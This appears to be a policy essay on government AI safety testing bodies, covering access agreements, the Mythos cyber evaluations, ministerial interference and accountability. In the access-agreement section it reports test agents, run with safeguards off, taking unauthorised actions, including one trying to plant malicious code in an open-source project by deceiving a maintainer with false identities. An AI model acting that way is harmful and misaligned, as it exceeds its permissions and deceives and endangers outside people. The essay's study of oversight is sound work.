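A company may be tempted to advertise a completed test as official approval. The UK institute tried to prevent this from the start. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, explained that the institute meant its results as early warnings of possible harm and would not label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

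### What an access agreement must settle

Timing is often the hardest point to settle. Some outside evaluators have had less than a week with a model before its release, and others more than 20 working days. Suppose a test takes three days to prepare and two to run, and on the last day the testers find that a fault in their own software made the model stop early. If they have only five days, they are left with a doubtful result. With 20, they can fix the fault and start again. During the extra time, the company's engineers must support the testers, and the company may have to delay the launch. The agreement should also cover later versions, since the company may keep improving the model after the test.

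The two sides must then decide how much access the testers get. With an ordinary connection, testers can send requests and read the answers. With more access, they might read the model's intermediate reasoning or examine its trained parameters, which could help explain its behaviour. But leaked parameters would do far more damage than a few leaked answers. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops with specialists to draw up a matrix of types of access and their security risks. An agency could use it to request the least access that would answer its question.

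Testers also need to know whether the company's safeguards will be on or off. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could make the model do, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who had got past them. Companies give the US centre versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

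Tests without safeguards can do harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 test runs at the UK institute in July 2026, in which AI agents had internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. One agent, which used Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried and failed to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, creating false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. An agreement for tests like these should name who will stop a run and who will contact any outsiders affected.

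The company and the testers must keep each other's secrets. The company wants to protect its designs, and the testers want to keep their methods secret so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. But an agency's parent ministry may have a right to see its records, and freedom of information law may apply to those records. The agency should tell the company about both possibilities before it promises secrecy.

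A sensible publication clause would give the company a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to identify trade secrets, and leave the final decision on what to publish to the agency. Without a deadline, a company could keep raising objections until its next model made the report irrelevant.

The agreement should also list the authorities that the agency must warn about a serious danger, such as the national cybersecurity agency. Foreign partners need a separate clause, because a company that has agreed to tests by one government may not want another to receive its model. The British and American institutes, for example, agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI, the British institute.

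### The Mythos Preview evaluation

The UK institute's quick report in April 2026 was on Claude Mythos Preview, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the scope, testing and publication in some detail, but not the terms of access, the security arrangements or any private exchange with Anthropic or ministers.

The testers used two kinds of cybersecurity test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". For the harder tasks, the institute averaged the results of five runs, each of up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

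Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of actions across several computers. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

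The model's three successes in ten attempts show that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which was designed to test attacks on industrial systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk.

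A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Chance could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

People disagree about how much danger such scores imply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the sceptics' argument that the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

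The evaluation's effect on decisions is hard to trace. Anthropic had already restricted the model when the institute published, so the public results cannot have caused this, although private findings might have contributed. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, but nobody had to follow that advice. Presidential advisers and business leaders shaped the US government's decision in June to restrict foreign access to the later Mythos 5, and Transformer's account does not describe the British findings as playing a role.

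The best-documented effect was that the institute decided it needed harder tests with active defences. In December it reported on Zero Energy, a new simulated network that had taken five months to design, build and secure, though it still had no human defence team. Two OpenAI models solved it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. An agency that agrees to test every new model must therefore budget for building new tests as well as running them.

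### Why the British testers had more influence

The leading AI companies are mostly American, but in 2026 the UK institute seems to have influenced them more than the US centre did. Transformer examined the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The documents list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. This measure may underrate the centre, which had run more than 40 evaluations by May. Some of its work is on classified systems, and companies cannot publish classified findings.

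The centre and the UK institute differ more clearly inside government. The centre's own department formally decided to block Mythos and Fable. The centre tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer found little sign that the evaluations affected the outcome. The UK institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and regulators use its findings.

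| Possible cause | UK institute | US centre | What it might explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | Almost six times as much | About $15 million in 2026 | How many models and risks the testers cover |
| Staff | More than three times as many | Few, but highly regarded | How many faults they find |
| Personal links | A senior leader also advises the prime minister | No permanent leader by November | How quickly findings reach decision-makers |
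| Legal form | Ministry unit without regulatory powers | Unit of an agency inside a ministry, without regulatory powers | Probably little |

The size of the funding gap depends on which funds are counted. ABC News puts the centre's budget at about one eighth of the institute's, probably because it counts only the annual $10 million. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years.

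The president's circle did not want the centre's advice, which explains its weakness in the Mythos decision better than a lack of money, staff or talent does. The centre had tested the model, and its head knew the technical facts. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Money and staff could still explain why the British testers find more faults.

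Personal links seem to matter more than legal form, but they last only while the same people and government are in place. Legal form can explain little because the two bodies' forms are so alike, though NIST adds another layer of management between the American testers and the commerce secretary.

This comparison covers only two bodies, and most of the differences favour the same one, so it is hard to separate the causes. A change in the United States may help. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. If the centre becomes more influential without more money or staff, personal links will look like the better explanation.

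### Advice, investigations and direct powers

The simplest way to get findings to people who can act on them is to advise a minister. After the UK institute's letter of 29 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair and called for international guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street. But an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also just alarmed the government. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham's full attention.

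Advice can reach a minister within a day and needs no new law, but it doesn't add to the minister's powers. Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks, but he had no AI safety law that let him order them to delay a model.

An agency can instead help officials investigate a particular case. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) plans to do this for inquiries under Article 16 of Japan's AI Act. Suppose a company's image model produces sexual deepfakes of real people, and the company blames users who tampered with it. J-AISI could run the original model, try the same requests and tell the investigators whether the model produces the deepfakes without tampering. The government could then give the company guidance or advice, but it could not fine the company.

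This makes a technical finding part of an official inquiry, so the testers need records good enough to prove which version they tested and to repeat the result if the company disputes it. They also need a rule about earlier voluntary tests, since companies will share less if investigators can use the results against them. The agency could promise to keep voluntary tests separate and run new ones for each investigation, with an exception for serious and immediate danger.

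The European Union has gone furthest by giving its testers' own organisation direct powers. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office, in roughly this order:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information.
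2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access through a technical connection or by other means, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
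4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. It would be €15 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million, because 3 per cent of that is only €3 million.

Testers at the AI Office can obtain a model that a company would rather withhold, but perhaps only after European customers have started using it, because the act does not make providers wait for the Commission's approval before releasing one. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

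### Do companies share more with testers who cannot punish them?

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament in July 2026 that the UK institute had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek. This fits the claim that companies are more open with a body that cannot fine them.

It fits other explanations too. Microsoft said it agreed to tests by both the UK institute and the US centre because good tests show whether its systems work as intended and help it stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyber-attacks (IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). Skilled testers would help the company do both, whether or not they could impose fines. Companies may also cooperate because they hope to avoid a law, which Narayan had declined to rule out.

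Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, but gave access to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's powers had not changed, and its inability to punish Anthropic did not secure access to the model. Companies may still, on average, give more access to bodies that cannot punish them, but this claim needs a better test. Researchers could compare how many days of access and how much technical help a company gives the UK institute and the AI Office for the same model, and whether it turns off the safeguards for each.

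Opponents of voluntary access argue that a company that can refuse a test can also set the test's terms. It can submit a harmless model and withhold a dangerous one, offer four days instead of 20, or insist on approving the report. The testers know that if their report is harsh, the company may refuse them access to its next model. Araujo and colleagues noted similar criticism in 2024, describing the institutes' relationship with industry as productively close but a possible threat to the institutes' impartiality.

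British MPs reached a similar view. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to decide what risks are acceptable, the UK institute to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could delay a release or pause high-risk training.

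Legal powers would not have solved the whole problem in September. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a US official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would do little to secure access to a model the company was not offering there.

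The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented big advances across the industry, and it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House reversed its position in October. The British government had no legal power to force either company to cooperate in the meantime.

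A government could combine the two approaches by setting a legal minimum and leaving the rest to agreement. The law might guarantee the testers 15 working days with any frontier model, including a version without safeguards, before its release in the country, and let a separate regulator penalise companies that refuse. Companies could still volunteer earlier versions, their own test results or their engineers' time. But they might treat the minimum as all they need to provide, so the agency would have to make its tests useful enough for them to offer more.

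## Protecting technical findings from political interference

Testers with full access to a model may still produce a result that their government would rather not publish. Ministers fund the work and answer for it in parliament, so they must be able to steer it. The relevant safeguards protect the testers' findings without limiting that power.

### Direction and interference

Ministers can properly set an agency's priorities and budget, but they interfere when they change, delay or suppress a finding. A minister who tells testers to spend next year on biological weapons risks instead of deepfakes is setting priorities, even if the testers think the choice is a mistake. But the minister's office is interfering if testers report that a model completed a simulated attack in "six of ten attempts" and the office changes this to "some attempts".

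Delaying a report is harder to classify as interference. Suppose testers discover that a model can break into a type of pump that hospitals use. A minister who withholds the report for two weeks while hospitals install a fix is protecting patients. If the minister still withholds it after the hospitals finish because the model's developer is about to announce a new data centre, the delay has become interference. During the first two weeks, outsiders could not tell which motive was behind the delay. An agency therefore needs a rule that limits how long a minister can delay a report and requires the minister to give a reason.

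A minister can also use priorities to avoid a finding, for instance by dropping a subject a week before the testers finish a report on it. Interference is more likely if the minister already knew the likely result, or if the instruction covers only one company rather than a whole subject. An instruction about a single developer, given by telephone after a draft report, is probably interference even if the minister describes it as setting priorities.

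The power to interfere with technical findings can do harm even if nobody uses it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges AI governance by six conditions from political theory. One of them, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that nobody should have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. Rost applies this condition to the people whom AI systems affect, but it also fits testers. If a minister can suppress a report without giving a reason, testers may soften their findings without being told to.

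### The US centre from June 2025 to November 2026

The main warning case is the US AI Safety Institute, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

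This was direction, since Lutnick announced it openly, listed several tasks and was not reacting to a particular finding. But one task was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gives the centre a reason to play down a fault its tests find in an American model if foreign regulators might act on it.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre. The White House removed him four days later. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people believed the same. A government could reasonably worry about letting someone run tests of a former employer's models, but it would normally check for such conflicts before the appointment or exclude the new head from tests of that employer's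 models.

Burns's removal showed his successors how quickly the White House could dismiss them, although it suppressed no findings because he had no time to produce any. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also became the centre's acting director, but the centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News.

On 5 May the centre announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 11 May, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later cited unnamed people who said White House officials had ordered the removal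 while they completed an executive order on AI. The page was the official record of which companies had agreed to tests, though it contained no test results.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order required the treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyber-attacks. The agencies are the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, and one that protects civilian infrastructure from cyber-attacks. Some officials complained that the order had a new group do work that the centre was already doing.

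About a week later, according to Hindustan Times, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that published research helps American companies develop better models and benchmarks, according to his office.

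The halt is the clearest case of interference in the sequence, because it covered the centre's findings themselves and had no public end date. But some of the centre's work still came out. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which covered the model's capabilities and how well it resisted hijacking and attempts to get past its safeguards. By mid-November NIST had also announced guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

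Both publications were politically easy, since one concerned a Chinese product and the other gave general advice. In August Khanna asked why the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such information seems unlikely to help an attacker. Lutnick's own list of tasks included malign foreign influence, so the administration can't easily defend the change as a new priority.

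The last two reports concern who directs the centre. In October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information about the plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A Commerce Department official told the site that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him. If so, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers when he stopped its publications. Nobody outside the government could have known this, because no public document set out who was in charge.

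On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House arrangement was informal. Two unnamed former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office. Critics feared that the office would alter or mute findings to please technology companies, but the report gave no example of an altered finding. Staff who report to a political appointee can also get a new boss within weeks. Later in November, the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

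### The centre's legal position and the administration's account

The centre's legal status seems to have changed little. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it remains part of NIST and so of the Commerce Department. On 24 November 2026, NIST's website still had a page for the centre, under its full new name, that listed nearly the same tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

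No statute sets out those tasks. Lutnick rewrote them in 2025 without asking Congress, and he or a successor could do so again. Congress controls the funding and provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A loan from a government technology fund raised the total to about $15 million.

The administration says it wants better coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. When the halt became known in June, a spokeswoman said many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and were working closely together. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report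 on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

The coordination argument has some merit, because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos. Some people told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. But officials can listen to testers without controlling what they publish. For example, a senior leader of Britain's AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes evaluations.

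Security is a better reason for some secrecy, because a report that explains how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same. This justifies leaving out the method, but the public can usually still learn that the model succeeded. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this approach overshadowed risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

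Freedom of information law has not given the public full access to information about the administration's voluntary AI testing framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

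### The bills to put the centre into law

The most advanced proposal is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, but the full House had still not voted on it in July. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Obernolte argues mainly for continuity. The centre did many of the same things under Presidents Biden and Trump, and he told a hearing in January that it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At the same hearing, Kratsios supported putting the centre into law but wanted it to focus on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. A law that mentioned only standards would leave a future secretary free to end the testing.

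The bill would protect the centre's existence and present functions, and fix its name in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Transformer, this stability would help insulate the centre from politics and might attract more talented staff.

Funding is less secure. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, but an authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend. Congress must provide the money each year through a separate law, and it could provide less than the authorised amount or nothing.

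Obernolte believes the amount is too low and that the centre needs about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment to that effect in committee but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House rule also barred the increase, because bills like this one cannot exceed a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, then $20 million. The table compares the amounts.

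| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget for 2026 | $10 million | Provided by Congress |
| Budget for 2026 with half of the loan | About $15 million | Temporary |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Authorisation only, for 2027 to 2032 |
| Obernolte's estimate of the need | About $100 million | Amendment withdrawn |

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, possibly as a standalone agency, and whether to give it more authority. It caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, although Obernolte wanted to remove the cap. Companies and other departments would have no new duty to act on the centre's findings.

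Neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions a provision in the bill for a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish. Without these provisions, the bill would have prevented few of the events of 2026. The White House could still have dismissed Burns and halted the reports, because establishing the centre in law does not by itself protect its director or require it to publish.

Two other proposals overlap with H.R. 9363. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. It would write the centre into law as part of NIST and make it easier for the government to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further. Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST, and have it license private organisations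 to audit models. That draft stalled largely because most Democrats opposed its override of many state AI laws.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may help the centre. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Democrats also have more reason than Republicans to limit the present White House's influence over the centre. The president would still have to sign the bill, and he might refuse if it restricted his own officials.

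### Britain's unfinished promise

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised to make the UK institute an arm's-length body with the independence to act in the interests of British citizens. He also promised a law to make AI companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. Two years later, neither had happened. The institute was still part of a ministry, with no statute of its own, and the government still described making it an arm's-length body as a plan.

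In the meantime, ministers renamed the institute, narrowed its remit and assigned it to a different department. All three decisions were ministerial direction, and the government announced each of them. A British government can make changes as large as these without a vote in parliament.

Publication depends on ministers' goodwill too. The institute released its November 2026 letter at Burnham's request. Another prime minister might have preferred to keep the warning private, and the institute had no legal duty to release it.

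The kind of arm's-length body that Kyle's promise produces also matters. In Britain the term includes executive agencies, which are not legally separate from their ministry. Ministers could create one without a new law and say they had kept the promise, while retaining nearly all their present control. A body with its own statute and board would have more protection, but creating it would take parliamentary time. Any new body would also have to satisfy the rule that departments create one only as a last resort.

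### Five safeguards

Each of the usual safeguards prevents a different kind of interference, so a government that adopts only one leaves the others possible.

| Safeguard | Interference it prevents | What a minister could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory mandate | Closing the body or quietly dropping one of its tasks | Starve the task of money or staff |
| Fixed term, with removal only for cause | Dismissing the head over an unwelcome finding | Choose a compliant successor when the term ends |
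| Multi-year funding | Cutting the budget in response to a report | Wait for the next settlement |
| Duty to publish | Suppressing a report or delaying it without limit | Claim a security exception |
| Written and published instructions | Giving private orders about a test or a report | Hint at what would be welcome |

The law setting out the body's mandate should say that it "must" evaluate advanced AI, because "may" would let a minister stop the work without breaking the law. It should name broad subjects, such as loss of human control over AI systems, rather than particular technologies that will soon be out of date. The minister could then decide how much effort each subject receives, but dropping one would require a new law, and so a public debate.

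A fixed term of five or six years that does not coincide with elections lets a director serve under more than one government. The term offers little protection if the government can dismiss the director at will. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from the post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The law should therefore limit dismissal to causes such as misconduct or incapacity, and require the minister to state the cause in writing.

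After the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, American courts may not let Congress protect an agency's director from being fired by the president. *Slaughter* concerned a commission with enforcement powers, so Congress might have more freedom to protect a director who only tests and advises, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

**Multi-year funding** makes it harder for ministers to punish a body for its findings. If a body receives five years of funding at once and publishes a damaging report in the second year, an angry minister would have to wait three years to cut its budget, and might have left office by then. Loans and one-off grants don't give this protection. The main drawback is less flexibility, because the price of computing may rise faster than the budget, or a new risk may require unplanned work. The law could let ministers add money during the period but not take it away.

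**Duty to publish.** A workable rule needs exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets, and it needs deadlines so that the exceptions do not swallow it. It could work as follows:

1. The testers finish a report, and the director approves it.
2. Security officials have 20 working days to mark passages that would help an attacker.
3. The body removes those passages and publishes the rest.
4. If security officials want to withhold the whole report, a minister must sign the decision and renew it every six months.
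5. The body publishes a list of all completed evaluations, including those whose reports remain secret.

CAISI, the US centre, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. During the American halt, a public list alone would have let Congress see which reports were missing after June, without having to rely on unnamed officials.

The minister's office should not see drafts before the director approves them. Ministers could receive the final text a day or two before publication so they can prepare a response. If testers find an urgent danger, they should warn ministers immediately, but the warning should not give ministers a right to edit the report.

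**Written and published instructions.** Canada uses this safeguard for its central bank. If the finance minister and the bank's governor disagree about monetary policy, the minister can impose a policy, but only through a written directive that the government must publish and present to parliament. Ministers have had this power since 1967 and apparently have never used it.

The same rule would suit AI testers. A minister could tell them to examine a particular model first, but the order would be public. An instruction to withhold a finding would be lawful only under the exceptions to the duty to publish. Staff would also need the right to ignore unwritten instructions, because otherwise the White House could still direct them privately by telephone.

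Joint testing with another country adds some protection. The US centre and the UK institute have worked together on tests, and if both hold the results, neither government can easily suppress them alone. Rost's condition of institutional resilience includes this kind of redundancy. The protection fails if the partners' agreement lets either one veto publication, so they should settle that point before testing starts.

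If a government can pass only one of the five, a duty to publish is the most valuable. It protects the findings directly, while the others mostly protect the organisation and people that produce them. The agency also needs a mandate, because a minister who cannot suppress a report can still try to stop the testing behind it.

### What a quasi-governmental form supplies by itself

Separate legal status does not guarantee any of the five safeguards, but it makes a statutory mandate more likely, because legislatures often create such agencies by law. That mandate may cover only the host agency and not the AI institute inside it. A 1970 law sets the duties of Japan's IPA, while government decisions and a committee's charter define the role of the Japan AI Safety Institute within it. South Korea's law names the AI safety institute, which better protects the testers' task.

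Fixed terms have the same weakness. A founding law may protect the head of the host agency from dismissal but not the director of the testing team, one level below. The agency head could then remove the director to please the minister.

Japan's system comes closest to written instructions, since the minister must set multi-year objectives and approve the agency's plan. This makes the priorities clear, but it does not stop an official from calling the testers about a draft. The objectives also do not guarantee funding for the whole period, and much of the Japanese institute's recent growth depends on a supplementary budget.

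A separate agency makes some interference harder. It runs its own website, so a ministry has to ask it to remove a page. It also employs its own staff, so the government could not simply reassign its senior officials to the head of government's office. These obstacles give a determined director time to object or warn parliament, but they do little if the minister can dismiss the director immediately.

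A unit inside a ministry can have all five safeguards if the legislature writes them into law. The US centre would be safer inside NIST, with a protected director and a duty to publish, than in a new agency whose head and budget depended on the commerce secretary. A government that chooses a quasi-governmental host should therefore write the safeguards into the host's founding law, or amend its existing law to include them, and name the testers as covered. It should do this before the first unwelcome finding, while ministers do not yet know which company or policy the findings will reflect badly on.

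## Holding the agency to account

Rules that stop a minister from dismissing the agency's director over a finding or editing its reports can also protect bad work. Other people then have to notice when the tests are careless or the staff have become too friendly with the companies. They will often have to do this without seeing the evidence, because unreleased models and many security tests are secret.

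### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor must answer to. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

This sense of accountability is narrower than the everyday one. Publishing a report on its website does not by itself make an agency accountable for it, because no specific person has to read the report and the agency does not have to answer questions. Asking hospitals which models to test next year is consultation rather than accountability, because it comes before the work. A minister's order to test a model is control, and it leads to accountability only if the minister later asks about the work, such as why the test took nine months, and can act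 on a poor answer.

The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can only expose waste and suggest improvements, but parliament can use their reports to press the minister, who can press the agency. Testers might face public criticism, a smaller budget or an order to repeat a test.

It can be hard to decide who should answer for a failure, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose a team inside a host agency reports no serious faults in a model, and criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's records. A court would probably deal with the host, because the host, not the team, has legal personality. Parliament would call the minister or the host's head, who takes the blame for everyone below. Scientists would look for the individuals who designed the test. Bovens also considers blaming every member of an organisation, but thinks this suits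 only special cases, such as small bodies that decide collectively.

Parliament's usual approach of questioning an agency's head works badly when the agency hosts an AI testing team, because the head may know little about AI testing. The agency's rules should therefore require the team's director to appear before Parliament as well.

### Who can question the testers

The parent minister usually has the widest access. Ministers can read classified findings, as well as company secrets if the access agreement allows it, and can change the agency's objectives or budget. But they can seldom tell a good test from a bad one, and sometimes they would rather not ask. For example, a minister who has just announced an investment by an AI company has little reason to complain that the tests of its model were too easy.

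Parliament can question the testers in public, but secrecy limits their answers. In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Other legislatures could request answers in the same form, so that officials can't withhold a whole answer because part of it is secret.

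The senators were in the minority and could not compel a reply. Democrats gain control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and with it the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). It is less clear which committee will use that power to investigate AI testing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a single House panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions. If each committee examines only the testing that falls within its jurisdiction, the testers may never have to account for all of their work.

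Whether the testers work in a government department or a separate agency affects what parliament hears. In Britain, civil servants who appear before a committee speak for their minister, so members who want the testers' own judgement may learn more from the head of a separate agency.

Auditors can examine the agency's accounts and, in many countries, whether its spending was effective. With security clearance, they can also read secret files. But they have no agreed standard for judging the agency's AI tests. *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of the Associated Press's November report on the US centre, cites experts such as Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, who warn that there is still no standard process for testing the safety of AI agents that act in the real world. An auditor could confirm that an agency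 ran 40 evaluations within its budget, but would need outside specialists to judge whether the evaluations were any good.

Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed legal rules. But if the founding law does not say what the agency must do, a judge has little to enforce. Few people would have grounds to sue over non-binding advice, either. The most likely plaintiff is a company that accuses the testers of leaking its secrets or wrongly calling its model dangerous. A patient harmed by a model the agency never tested would probably not succeed in court. When a case goes ahead, the judge may have to hear the secret evidence in private, and outsiders will learn little from the case.

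Freedom of information laws let journalists obtain documents without waiting for parliament to take an interest. The documents give the other forums facts to work with, but the laws cannot make anyone justify what the documents show. They also usually exempt trade secrets and national security information, which make up much of what AI testers hold. A requester is therefore more likely to get the dates and costs of tests than the results.

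To judge the testers' methods, other scientists need to know the exact version of the model, the test questions, the settings and the number of attempts. The agency has to keep current questions secret, but it can publish those it has replaced. It can also let a partner institute repeat a sample of its tests under the same confidentiality terms. Peers can do little more than damage a tester's reputation, because AI testing has no equivalent of the tribunals that can end a doctor's career.

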